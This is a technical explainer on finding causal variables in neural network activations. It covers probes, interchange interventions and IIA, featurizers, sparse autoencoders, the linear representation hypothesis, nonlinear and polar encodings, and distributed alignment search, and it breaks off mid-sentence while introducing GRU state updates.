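# Recovering Nonlinear Causal Variables from Neural Network Representations

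## What is a causal variable in a neural network, and how is one tested?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up the number produced at each step, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out. Many of its findings are claims about causal variables. A causal variable is a quantity in a hypothesised algorithm, such as a running sum, that some part of the network carries and later parts use.

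Most methods for finding causal variables assume that the network represents each one along a straight direction or in a flat subspace of its activations. Some quantities seem to lie along curves or in other shapes that no flat subspace isolates. Recovering a nonlinear causal variable means finding such a quantity, separating it from the other information in the same activations, and showing that the network's output depends on it.

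### Activations and algorithms

At any point in its computation, a neural network holds a list of $d$ numbers called the activation vector $h$. Current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one such vector for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream, and it carries information from each layer to later ones. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

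The algorithm is described by a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. Input variables don't depend on any other variable in the model, and no variable depends on the output. All other variables are intermediate variables.

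Suppose a network has learned to add three digits and give the last digit of the total, $(a+b+c) \bmod 10$. One hypothesis has a single intermediate variable:

$$S = (a+b) \bmod 10, \qquad O = (S + c) \bmod 10.$$

A rival hypothesis adds $b$ and $c$ first, and another has no intermediate step. All of these hypotheses give the same answer on all 1,000 inputs, so we can't tell which is right from the network's answers to those inputs alone. Only an intervention, which replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, can distinguish them. For example, we can set $S$ to 9 regardless of $a$ and $b$ and observe the effect on the output.

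### Why reading a quantity is not enough

The older way to look for $S$ is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the quantity from the activation vector. If the probe does well, the activation contains the information, but the network may not use it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes a tiny network in which a variable can be decoded but has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers $i, j, k$ and has three hidden units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read $i+j$ from the first unit without error, but overwriting that unit with any number leaves the output unchanged.

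In trained networks, a probe can also mislead by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe with no limit on its complexity measures only how much information the activation contains about the target. Any layer that still carries $a$ and $b$ separately contains all the information about $S$, so a flexible enough probe will recover $S$ by doing the addition itself.

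*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) shows the same gap in language models. Probes predicted which animal a model would name in its next sentence, with moderate success in the better cases (F1 scores near 0.6 for two Qwen3 models). The experimenters then copied the last token's activations, at every layer, from one prompt into another. They got the exact match they were looking for less than 10% of the time. A failed transplant at one token does not rule out that the model also keeps the plan elsewhere, but the probes' scores did not predict the failure.

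### The interchange intervention

An interchange intervention tests use directly. It needs two inputs: the base input, whose run the experimenter alters, and the source input, which supplies the new value. The experimenter

1. runs the network on the source input and records the activation at the place where $S$ is thought to be;
2. runs the network on the base input up to the same place;
3. overwrites the relevant part of the base activation with the recorded one;
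4. lets the rest of the network run, and compares its output with what the causal model gives under the same swap.

Many papers call this activation patching, though some use that name for other edits to activations as well.

Geiger and Lu's paper uses the inputs $(1,2,3)$ and $(4,5,6)$ for plain addition. Here they are the base and the source, and the output is the last digit of the sum. The base alone gives $S=3$ and an output of 6, and the source alone gives $S=9$ and an output of 5. Putting the source's $S$ into the base run gives the causal model $S=9$ and $c=3$, so it predicts 2, the last digit of 12. A network would output 2 only if the swapped part behaved like $S$. It would output 6 if the swap had no effect, and 5 if the swap carried over the whole source input.

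The experimenter takes the new value from a real input, rather than writing in arbitrary numbers, because a recorded activation has a known meaning under the hypothesis. The network produced this activation while processing $(4,5,6)$, so if the hypothesis is right, it stands for $S=9$. An arbitrary vector has no such meaning, so the causal model gives no prediction for it.

The same test works on language models. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) gives the example of the carried one in two-digit addition. The base is 17+25, which carries a one, and the source is 30+47, which does not. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the model's answer to 17+25 from 42 to 32. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) swapped the starting month between questions put to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. If the base asks for two months after April and the source for six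 months after October, the model should answer December, which is two months after October. At the right place inside the network, such swaps produced the expected answer more than 95% of the time.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap could be luck. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps, over a set $D$ of base and source pairs, after which the network gives the predicted output:

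$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network's output on } b \text{ after the swap from } s \;=\; \text{causal model's output after the same swap}\,\big].$$

Five pairs from the digit task show what goes into the average.

| Base | Source | $S$ from source | Predicted output | Ordinary output, base | Ordinary output, source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | (4,5,6) | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
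| (4,5,6) | (1,2,3) | 3 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| (7,8,0) | (2,2,9) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| (3,3,5) | (9,7,1) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| (1,2,3) | (0,8,3) | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

If the network returned 2, 9, 4, 1 and 6 after the five swaps, it would match four predictions and its IIA would be 0.8. The full test has 1,000 × 1,000 ordered pairs. For larger tasks, experimenters test a sample of the pairs.

The last two rows are weak evidence because a faulty swap can still produce the right output. In the pair with source (9,7,1), both inputs have $S=6$, so a swap that does nothing passes. In the pair with source (0,8,3), both inputs have $c=3$, so a swap that carries over the whole source input passes. Each coincidence occurs in a tenth of all pairs, so either kind of failure still gets an IIA of 0.1. On a task with a yes-or-no answer, that baseline is closer to 0.5, so a score of 0.6 means very little there, even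 though it would look respectable on the digit task.

A perfect score is ambiguous, because the swapped part of the activation may hold $a$ and $b$ separately, before the network has added them. The swap then carries both across, the network adds them later, and every prediction for $S$ comes true. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case in a version of the language model BERT. One place in the network scored 100% for the relation "this word entails that one", but closer inspection showed that it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words.

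The meaning of a score also depends on the causal model being tested. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested seven hypotheses at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the full sum was left. In between, partial sums such as $X+Y$ got intermediate scores, and there was no clear stage at which the network had added two numbers but not yet the third. The hypothesis whose only intermediate variable is the full sum scored perfectly at every layer, including those where the network had not yet added anything. This hypothesis is trivial because its variable is the answer itself, so swapping everything relevant to the answer always satisfies it.

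### Featurizers

The steps above left open which part of the activation to overwrite. Single neurons are the obvious candidates and usually the wrong ones, because one neuron tends to take part in storing several quantities at once. A featurizer deals with this. It is a map $F$ from the activation vector to new coordinates that an experimenter can read and change separately, with a way back, $F^{-1}$. To swap a variable, choose the set $\Pi$ of coordinates that supposedly carry it, and compute

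$$h_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}(z), \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} F(h_{\text{source}})_i & i \in \Pi \\ F(h_{\text{base}})_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The 2023 paper by Geiger, Wu and colleagues has a two-neuron case that one can check by hand. The network computes "$p$ and $q$" from inputs that are 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees,

$$H_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad H_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ,$$

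and it answers "true" when $H_1 + H_2 > 1.8$. It never makes a mistake. Now take $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source, and swap the variable for $p$. The causal model then has both inputs true and predicts "true". Swapping the neuron $H_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, and the network answers "false". But if the experimenter first rotates the two neurons back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are $p$ and $q$ themselves. Swapping the coordinate for $p$ and rotating forward again gives 1.88, and the network answers "true". The variable was there all along, spread over both neurons.

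The rotation in this example was known in advance, but distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by gradient descent. The definition does not require $F$ to be a rotation, or even linear, and *MIB* explicitly allows nonlinear featurizers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public contest in which entries for finding causal variables consist of a featurizer and a location in the network. The organisers score these entries by intervening in the featurizer's coordinates.

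### Causal abstraction

IIA is a graded version of a stricter relation. An alignment assigns to each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network, along with a rule $\tau$ that translates states of the network into values of the variables. Parts of the network with no assigned variable drop out of the description. The algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of the network $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I$ that the alignment covers,

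$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Researchers can check every case if the network is small enough. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues checks a hand-built network that takes two pairs of shapes and determines whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one intermediate variable and 531,441 for swapping both from different sources. The equation holds in all of them, as intended. Trained networks rarely satisfy it exactly, so researchers report IIA and disagree about how high it needs to be. IIA also compares only final outputs, whereas the equation covers every variable in the algorithm.

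### The sparse autoencoder

Everything so far started from a hypothesis about the algorithm. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without one. Its makers train it on a large collection of activation vectors, with the aim of rebuilding each vector from a few entries of a learned dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i .$$

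The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Each $f_i$, together with the decoder direction $d_i$ that it multiplies, is a latent, and there are many more latents than the activation has numbers ($m \gg d$). The usual training loss is

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| .$$

Its first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, TopK, needs no sparsity penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest values of $f$ for each activation and sets the others to zero.

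To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually collect the inputs on which $f_i$ is largest and look for what they have in common. Like a probe's result, this interpretation needs to be checked by intervention. Removing a set of latents means subtracting their terms $f_i d_i$ from $h$. Swapping them means adding $\big(f_i(h_{\text{source}}) - f_i(h_{\text{base}})\big)\,d_i$ for each latent. Both edits leave the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, and that error can be large. An SAE is therefore only approximately a featurizer, because decoding its latents does not recover $h$ exactly.

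In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to analyze a linear probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives approximately $\sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, so the size of $w \cdot d_i$ measures how strongly the probe depends on latent $i$. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by this measure, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing latents that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. When they repeated the test over five random seeds, the gap was smaller (about 10% against 6%),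 but the order stayed the same.

The SAE's encoder contains a threshold, so the step from $h$ to $f$ is not linear. Researchers still count the SAE as a linear-feature method because of its decoder. Each latent can only add a larger or smaller amount of one fixed direction to the rebuilt activation, so $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of these directions. The threshold determines whether a latent is active, and in the ReLU version, an active latent's value is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant. A single latent can therefore capture only a quantity that grows along a straight line. If the ten values of $S$ lay along a curve, no single $d_i$ could trace them, and the SAE would have to spread $S$ over several latents.

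## What does it mean for a variable to be encoded nonlinearly?

Researchers call encodings "nonlinear" for several reasons, and linear methods work well for most of them. The table gives examples using the running sum $S = (a+b) \bmod 10$ from the digit task. Here $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions in activation space, $\theta = 2\pi S/10$ is $S$ expressed as an angle, and $r$ is another variable encoded in the same activation.

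| Place of $S$ | Contribution to the activation | Smallest linear swap that changes $S$ and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| On one direction | $S\,u$ | The component along $u$ |
| On a circle in a plane | $\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v$ | The plane of $u$ and $v$ |
| On a helix | $\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v + S\,w$ | The space of $u$, $v$ and $w$ |
| In the angle of a point at distance $r$ from the origin | $r\cos\theta\,u + r\sin\theta\,v$ | None |

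### Lines, planes and curves

A network can compute a variable nonlinearly and still store it linearly. $S$ is a nonlinear function of the digits because it drops from 9 back to 0 when $a+b$ reaches 10, so a network needs nonlinear steps to compute it. But if the network then stores the result along $u$, an experimenter can intervene on $S$ by swapping only the component along $u$.

A variable can also appear to be encoded nonlinearly because experimenters are probing for the wrong variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move records from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white scored 62–75%, while linear probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move scored 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The network therefore encoded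 the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The colour probes did worse because a stone's colour is an exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce.

Representing an angle as a point on a circle takes two dimensions. Projecting the circle onto any one direction gives a line segment, and almost every point on that segment corresponds to two different angles. Swapping the value along only one direction usually moves the point off the circle, but swapping the whole plane transfers the angle correctly. DAS can learn a plane as easily as a line, so a linear search with two dimensions finds this variable.

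A representation that lies in a flat subspace need not form a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to work out the relative positions of the 1,000 most populous US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%.

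The helix in the third row of the table is an example of a manifold, which is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations that a concept traces out as its value changes. A helix is a one-dimensional curve, but the smallest flat subspace that contains it has three dimensions (*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, 2026). *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) notes that a manifold with few dimensions of its own may still spread over many directions of the activation space.

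Curvature alone does not break an interchange intervention. The new value comes from a real source input, so if the swap covers the manifold's whole span, the resulting activation still lies on the curve. However, a wider span leaves fewer dimensions for other information, and the swap also transfers anything else the network encodes in that span.

Curvature does matter for edits that move an activation in a straight line. Goodfire's essay *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The activations for the car's positions lie along a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly up and down the hill. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images, and sometimes the line crossed another part of the curve and the car jumped to the corresponding position.

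### Two variables in one plane

The polar code in the last row poses a different kind of problem. The activation $(r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta)$ holds two variables in two dimensions, but neither variable has a dimension of its own. If the base is $(2,0)$, with $r=2$ and $\theta=0^\circ$, and the source is $(0,1)$, with $r=1$ and $\theta=90^\circ$, then swapping only $\theta$ should keep the base's distance and take the source's angle, which gives $(0,2)$.

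A one-dimensional projection swap picks a unit vector $e$ and replaces the base's component along $e$ with the source's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(e\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,e .$$

Swapping the first neuron gives $(0,0)$, and swapping the second gives $(2,1)$. For any choice of $e$, the step from the base to $h_{\text{new}}$ is perpendicular to the remaining step from $h_{\text{new}}$ to the source, so all reachable points lie on the circle whose diameter runs from base to source. This circle has centre $(1, 0.5)$ and radius 1.12. The target $(0,2)$ is 1.80 from the centre, so no choice of $e$ reaches it. Swapping the whole plane gives the source, $(0,1)$, which has the right angle but changes $r$ from 2 to 1.

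Axes that are not perpendicular can rescue this particular pair, but no linear swap works for all pairs. Every linear swap has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I-P)\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}$$

for a fixed matrix $P$. Now double the length of the source vector. Its angle stays the same, so the correct result stays the same too. But the term $P\,h_{\text{source}}$ doubles, and the result can only stay the same if that term is zero. Since this holds for every source, $P$ copies nothing, and the swap does nothing.

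A change to polar coordinates solves the problem. The featurizer is

$$F(x,y) = \big(\sqrt{x^2+y^2},\; \text{angle of } (x,y)\big),$$

which maps the base to $(2, 0^\circ)$ and the source to $(1, 90^\circ)$. Taking $r$ from the base and $\theta$ from the source gives $(2, 90^\circ)$, and $F^{-1}$ maps this to $(2\cos 90^\circ, 2\sin 90^\circ) = (0,2)$. The map breaks down only at the origin, where the angle could be anything. *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (2023), which describes networks designed to put different information into a vector's length and its orientation, gives this as a reason for storing the vectors in ordinary coordinates.

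The whole-plane swap changes $r$ along with $\theta$, so it lacks isolation, the property that changing one recovered variable leaves the others unchanged. The swap still gets an IIA of 100% if the tested output depends only on $\theta$. An experimenter can detect the change in $r$ only by testing an output that depends on $r$.

It is less clear how often trained networks use codes of this kind. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes one example, a recurrent network that stores token positions in concentric layers, like an onion. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues trained probes on the difference between two words' activations. After a learned linear map, the length of the difference indicated whether the words were grammatically linked, and its direction indicated the type of link, such as subject or object.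 Their probe scored 95% at telling types apart, compared with 74% for an older probe trained on distances alone and 50% for guessing. These probing results don't show that the models use length and direction separately.

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) reports interventions on the internal representations of image classifiers. Replacing the magnitudes with generic ones preserved accuracy, while randomizing the phases reduced it to chance. These results are consistent with a code in which the phase angle carries the object's identity. The magnitude could still carry a second variable that some other output would need.

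### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for linear methods rests largely on the linear representation hypothesis. In its one-dimensional form, it holds that an activation is a sum of many features, each along its own direction:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\,v_i ,\qquad |v_i\cdot v_j| \le \delta \ \text{ for } i\neq j .$$

Each $f_i$ is a single number that is zero on most inputs, and each $v_i$ is a fixed unit vector. Because the bound $\delta$ is small but not zero, the network can represent far more features than the activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. The sum has the same form as the decoder of a sparse autoencoder.

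Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a multidimensional form:

$$h = \sum_i V_i\,f_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is a short vector of numbers, and the matrix $V_i$ maps it into a low-dimensional subspace of the activation space. The subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular, and no feature can be split into simpler ones (in a sense defined below). The number of such features a network can represent still grows exponentially with the activation's dimension, though the guaranteed exponent shrinks with the square of the feature's dimension.

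Any sum of multidimensional features is also a sum of one-dimensional features, because a plane can always be written as two directions. The two forms differ in which directions they group into a single feature. If $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ are separate features, a network could in principle have one without the other, but if they form a single feature, neither is meaningful alone.

Researchers disagree about whether the multidimensional form should count as "linear". In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah concedes that Anthropic's earlier definition had mixed up two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah would keep the word for the second claim, which means that features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling up. A circle can be linear in this sense, because each point on it defines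 a ray from the origin, with the angle determining the meaning and the distance from the origin determining the strength. A probe for "Tuesday" still finds a direction, so the existing evidence from probes and steering vectors still applies. Much of the field's work would need rethinking if addition and scaling failed.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the same broad view. Goodfire acknowledges that some definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry, but uses the word narrowly, for a concept represented as a direction, with its intensity given by the length along that direction. Engels and colleagues accept both readings, under which their circles count as linear because they lie in a flat subspace, but also as nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

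For a circle of fixed size, the disagreement is mostly about terminology, since everyone agrees on the geometry and a two-dimensional linear swap works. If $r$ is the intensity of a feature and $\theta$ is its meaning, the polar code meets both of Olah's conditions and therefore counts as linear under the broad definition. But no linear interchange can change the meaning while keeping the intensity. So calling an encoding linear doesn't determine whether a linear method can isolate the variable.

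*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation (the network writes features along directions) from linear accessibility (a linear probe can read them back). In the polar plane, a linear probe can read $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$ perfectly, but not $r$ or $\theta$.

### When is a plane one feature?

The multidimensional hypothesis needs a rule for telling a true two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that someone has plotted together. Engels and colleagues define a feature $f$ as a function that assigns a vector of $d_f$ numbers to some subset of the inputs, on which the feature is active. It is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split it into two parts,

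$$R f + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

whose joint distribution over the active inputs meets at least one of two conditions:

$$\text{separable:}\quad p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b), \qquad\qquad \text{mixture:}\quad p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b).$$

In a separable feature, $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent. The paper's example is latitude and longitude. In a mixture, $b$ is zero on a share $w$ of the inputs ($\delta$ denotes a distribution with all its probability at zero), and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breed is a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because a dog is only one breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

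Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the authors measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min_R\, I(a;b).$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing $a$ tells you about $b$, and it is zero when they are independent. For a two-dimensional feature, the procedure tries 1,000 rotation angles, sorts the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and computes

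$$\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,\log\frac{s_{ij}}{\text{row}_i\;\text{col}_j} ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the share of the points in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $\text{row}_i$ and $\text{col}_j$ are the shares in that whole row and that whole column.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; \Pr\!\Big(\,|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\,\Big).$$

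Gradient descent searches for the best direction $v$ and offset $c$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the published example. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

A ring with evenly spread points passes both tests. It looks the same after any rotation, and knowing $a$ always narrows $b$ down to two values, so $S$ stays well above zero. The band that contains the most points lies just inside the edge of the ring and holds about 22% of them. Two features that are never active together form a cross. If each is active half of the time, a band along one arm contains at least half of the points. When 1,000 groups of SAE latents in GPT-2 small were ranked by the product of $S$ and $1 - M_\epsilon$, the circles already spotted by eye came 9th (weekdays), 15th (years) and 28th (months).

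The definition is purely statistical, as the authors say, so the features it identifies may not be the causal variables a network uses. In the polar code, suppose $r$ and $\theta$ are independent and spread so that the points form a round bell-shaped cloud. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are then also independent, so $S = 0$ and the plane counts as two separate features, one for each coordinate. But a network that uses $r$ and $\theta$ uses neither coordinate by itself. If $r$ instead takes only the values 1 and 2, the points form two rings, and the plane counts as one irreducible feature even though it holds two independent variables. The test considers only rotations and shifts, so it can't split the plane into curved coordinates such as $r$ and $\theta$.

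A ring in a plot is even weaker evidence. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on data recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each Wikipedia passage. Its vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. But each month was a separate yes-or-no feature, not an angle of a single "month" variable. Several months could be present at once, and a linear decoder recovered all twelve (again with an $R^2$ of 0.98). Prieto and colleagues call these presence-coding features. Features that hold a quantity, such as a city's coordinates or the sine and cosine of an angle, are value-coding.

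### Activations as sums of manifolds

Neither form of the hypothesis describes the shape a feature takes inside its subspace. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a model of activations that does, called the additive mixture of manifolds:

$$h = \sum_{i\in A} g_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

$\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold for concept $i$, $m_i$ is a point on it, and $g_i$ maps that point into activation space. The set $A$ contains the few concepts active on the input. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the one-dimensional hypothesis. In general, each manifold lies in a flat subspace of $k_i$ dimensions, and superposition occurs when the $k_i$ add up to more than the number of dimensions in activation space.

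Fel and colleagues adopt the same model and point out that it poses two problems at once, identifying which concepts are active and locating the activation on each manifold. The first means choosing a few concepts from a long list, and the second means learning a shape. Both groups offer the model as a working assumption. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, since no one has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

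The model is nonlinear only inside each term, because the terms are added together. A polar code fits into it as a single two-dimensional manifold, a disc with coordinates $r$ and $\theta$. The model doesn't specify which coordinates on the disc the network uses, so even after finding the disc, we need an intervention to identify them.

### Why the claim concerns one site

A variable can be nonlinear at one layer and linear at the next. Suppose the polar plane feeds eight neurons, each with a ReLU, whose input directions $e_1, \dots, e_8$ point at multiples of $45^\circ$. Add up their outputs:

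$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} \mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot e_j) .$$

The total lies between $2.41\,r$ and $2.61\,r$, whatever the angle. It is 4.83 for the base $(2,0)$ and 2.41 for the source $(0,1)$. The next weight matrix can write this total along a single direction, where the value is proportional to $r$ to within about 4%. The network therefore encodes $r$ nonlinearly before these neurons and almost linearly after them.

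Lee and colleagues therefore argue that anyone making a claim about linear representation must specify the model, location, feature and dataset, and whether the network uses the representation or merely forms it. The dataset matters because if every input in the test set has $r = 1$, the polar code is just a circle, and swapping the plane changes only $\theta$.

Evidence from one layer may also not hold for another. According to the survey, the main theoretical arguments for linear structure apply only to the last layer, just before the model turns its activation into a prediction. But experiments tend to find linear structure most clearly in the middle layers, and no one has yet explained the mismatch.

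## How do linear methods search for a causal variable, and when do they miss it?

The standard linear search is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. The experimenter supplies a candidate algorithm, and gradient descent searches for a linear subspace of the activation that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. If the search finds none, the network may encode the variable nonlinearly, but there are several more ordinary explanations to rule out first.

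### Distributed alignment search

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a site (a layer and a token position) and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Start with a matrix $R$ of $d$ rows and $k$ columns. The columns are perpendicular unit vectors, so $R^\top R = I$, and they span the candidate subspace.
3. For each pair of base and source inputs, overwrite the base activation with

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R\,\big(R^\top h_{\text{source}} - R^\top h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

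4. Let the rest of the network run, and compute the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(y_{b,s}\big),$$

where $y_{b,s}$ is the output that the algorithm gives after the same swap, and $p_R(y_{b,s})$ is the probability that the patched network assigns to it.

5. Adjust $R$ to lower the loss, keeping its columns perpendicular and the network's own weights fixed. Repeat from step 3.
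6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The product $R^\top h$ gives the activation's $k$ coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying by $R$ turns them back into a vector. The part of the activation perpendicular to the subspace keeps its base value. The loss uses probabilities because IIA only counts whether each output is correct, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

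In the two-neuron network for "$p$ and $q$", the goal of the search is to find a direction that carries $p$ by itself. With $k=1$, $R$ is one direction, at some angle to the axis of the first neuron. The four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source. At $0^\circ$, the swap replaces only the first neuron, and 15 of the 16 pairs give the correct output. At $45^\circ$, it transfers the network's whole answer, and 12 pairs are correct. Only a direction near $20^\circ$ carries $p$ by itself, and there all 16 are correct. The result at $0^\circ$ shows that a wrong direction can score well when few pairs can reveal the error.

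The same search can be run on a language model at a larger scale. Feucht and colleagues used 3,584 training pairs and 512 test pairs for each of their tasks about months and weekdays, all from questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly. They searched every layer for each $k$ from 1 to 8. In the best case, 8 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough to swap the starting weekday with a test IIA of 98.7%.

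A single rotation can also give each of several variables its own block of coordinates. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses one block for a running count, one for the phase of the task, and a third for everything that is not part of the algorithm.

### The size of the subspace

DAS learns the direction of the subspace but not its size, $k$. If $k$ is too small, the swap moves only part of the variable. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with 16 neurons per layer to determine whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. When they searched its first layer for the two equality relations, IIA was 0.88 with one dimension per relation, 0.97 with two, and 1.00 with eight, which takes up the whole layer. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on training pairs.

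If $k$ is too large, the swap transfers other information along with the variable. At $k=d$, the formula reduces to $h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{source}}$, and there is nothing left to learn. The swap can also transfer too much when $k$ is well below $d$. Pîslar and colleagues gave each variable 256 of the several thousand dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream across all tokens, and got similar results with 64 and 128. These subspaces were large enough to hold the three separate numbers, which is why the "full sum" passed even in the early layers.

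Searching again inside a subspace can show whether it holds more than the intended variable. Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation, learned a second one within the subspace, and tested whether half of the dimensions carried the identity of a single input. In BERT's "entailment" subspace, this inner search scored 0.97 to 0.98 for word identity, so the subspace held the words themselves. In the equality network it scored about 0.51, which is chance, so the subspace held the equality relation but not the objects' identities.

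A wide hidden layer can also raise IIA, even without training. The same paper reports running DAS on untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The paper interprets these results as evidence that DAS can't build new behaviour from random structure, which seems right for the small networks. The results for the wide networks suggest that a high IIA should be compared with the IIA of an untrained network of the same width.

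Experimenters usually try several subspace sizes $k$ and keep the one that works best. This favours large subspaces, and Feucht and colleagues report that the largest $k$ usually performed best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced the manual search with Boundless DAS, which gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and learns these weights together with the rotation. Training gradually pushes the weights to 0 or 1, so each coordinate ends up inside or outside the subspace (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, 2026). This sets the subspace's size automatically, but the subspace may still contain information beyond the variable.

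### A code that linear searches missed

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found the clearest known failure. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older design that transformers have largely displaced in language modelling. A GRU reads one token at a time and keeps a single activation vector, its state, which it updates by

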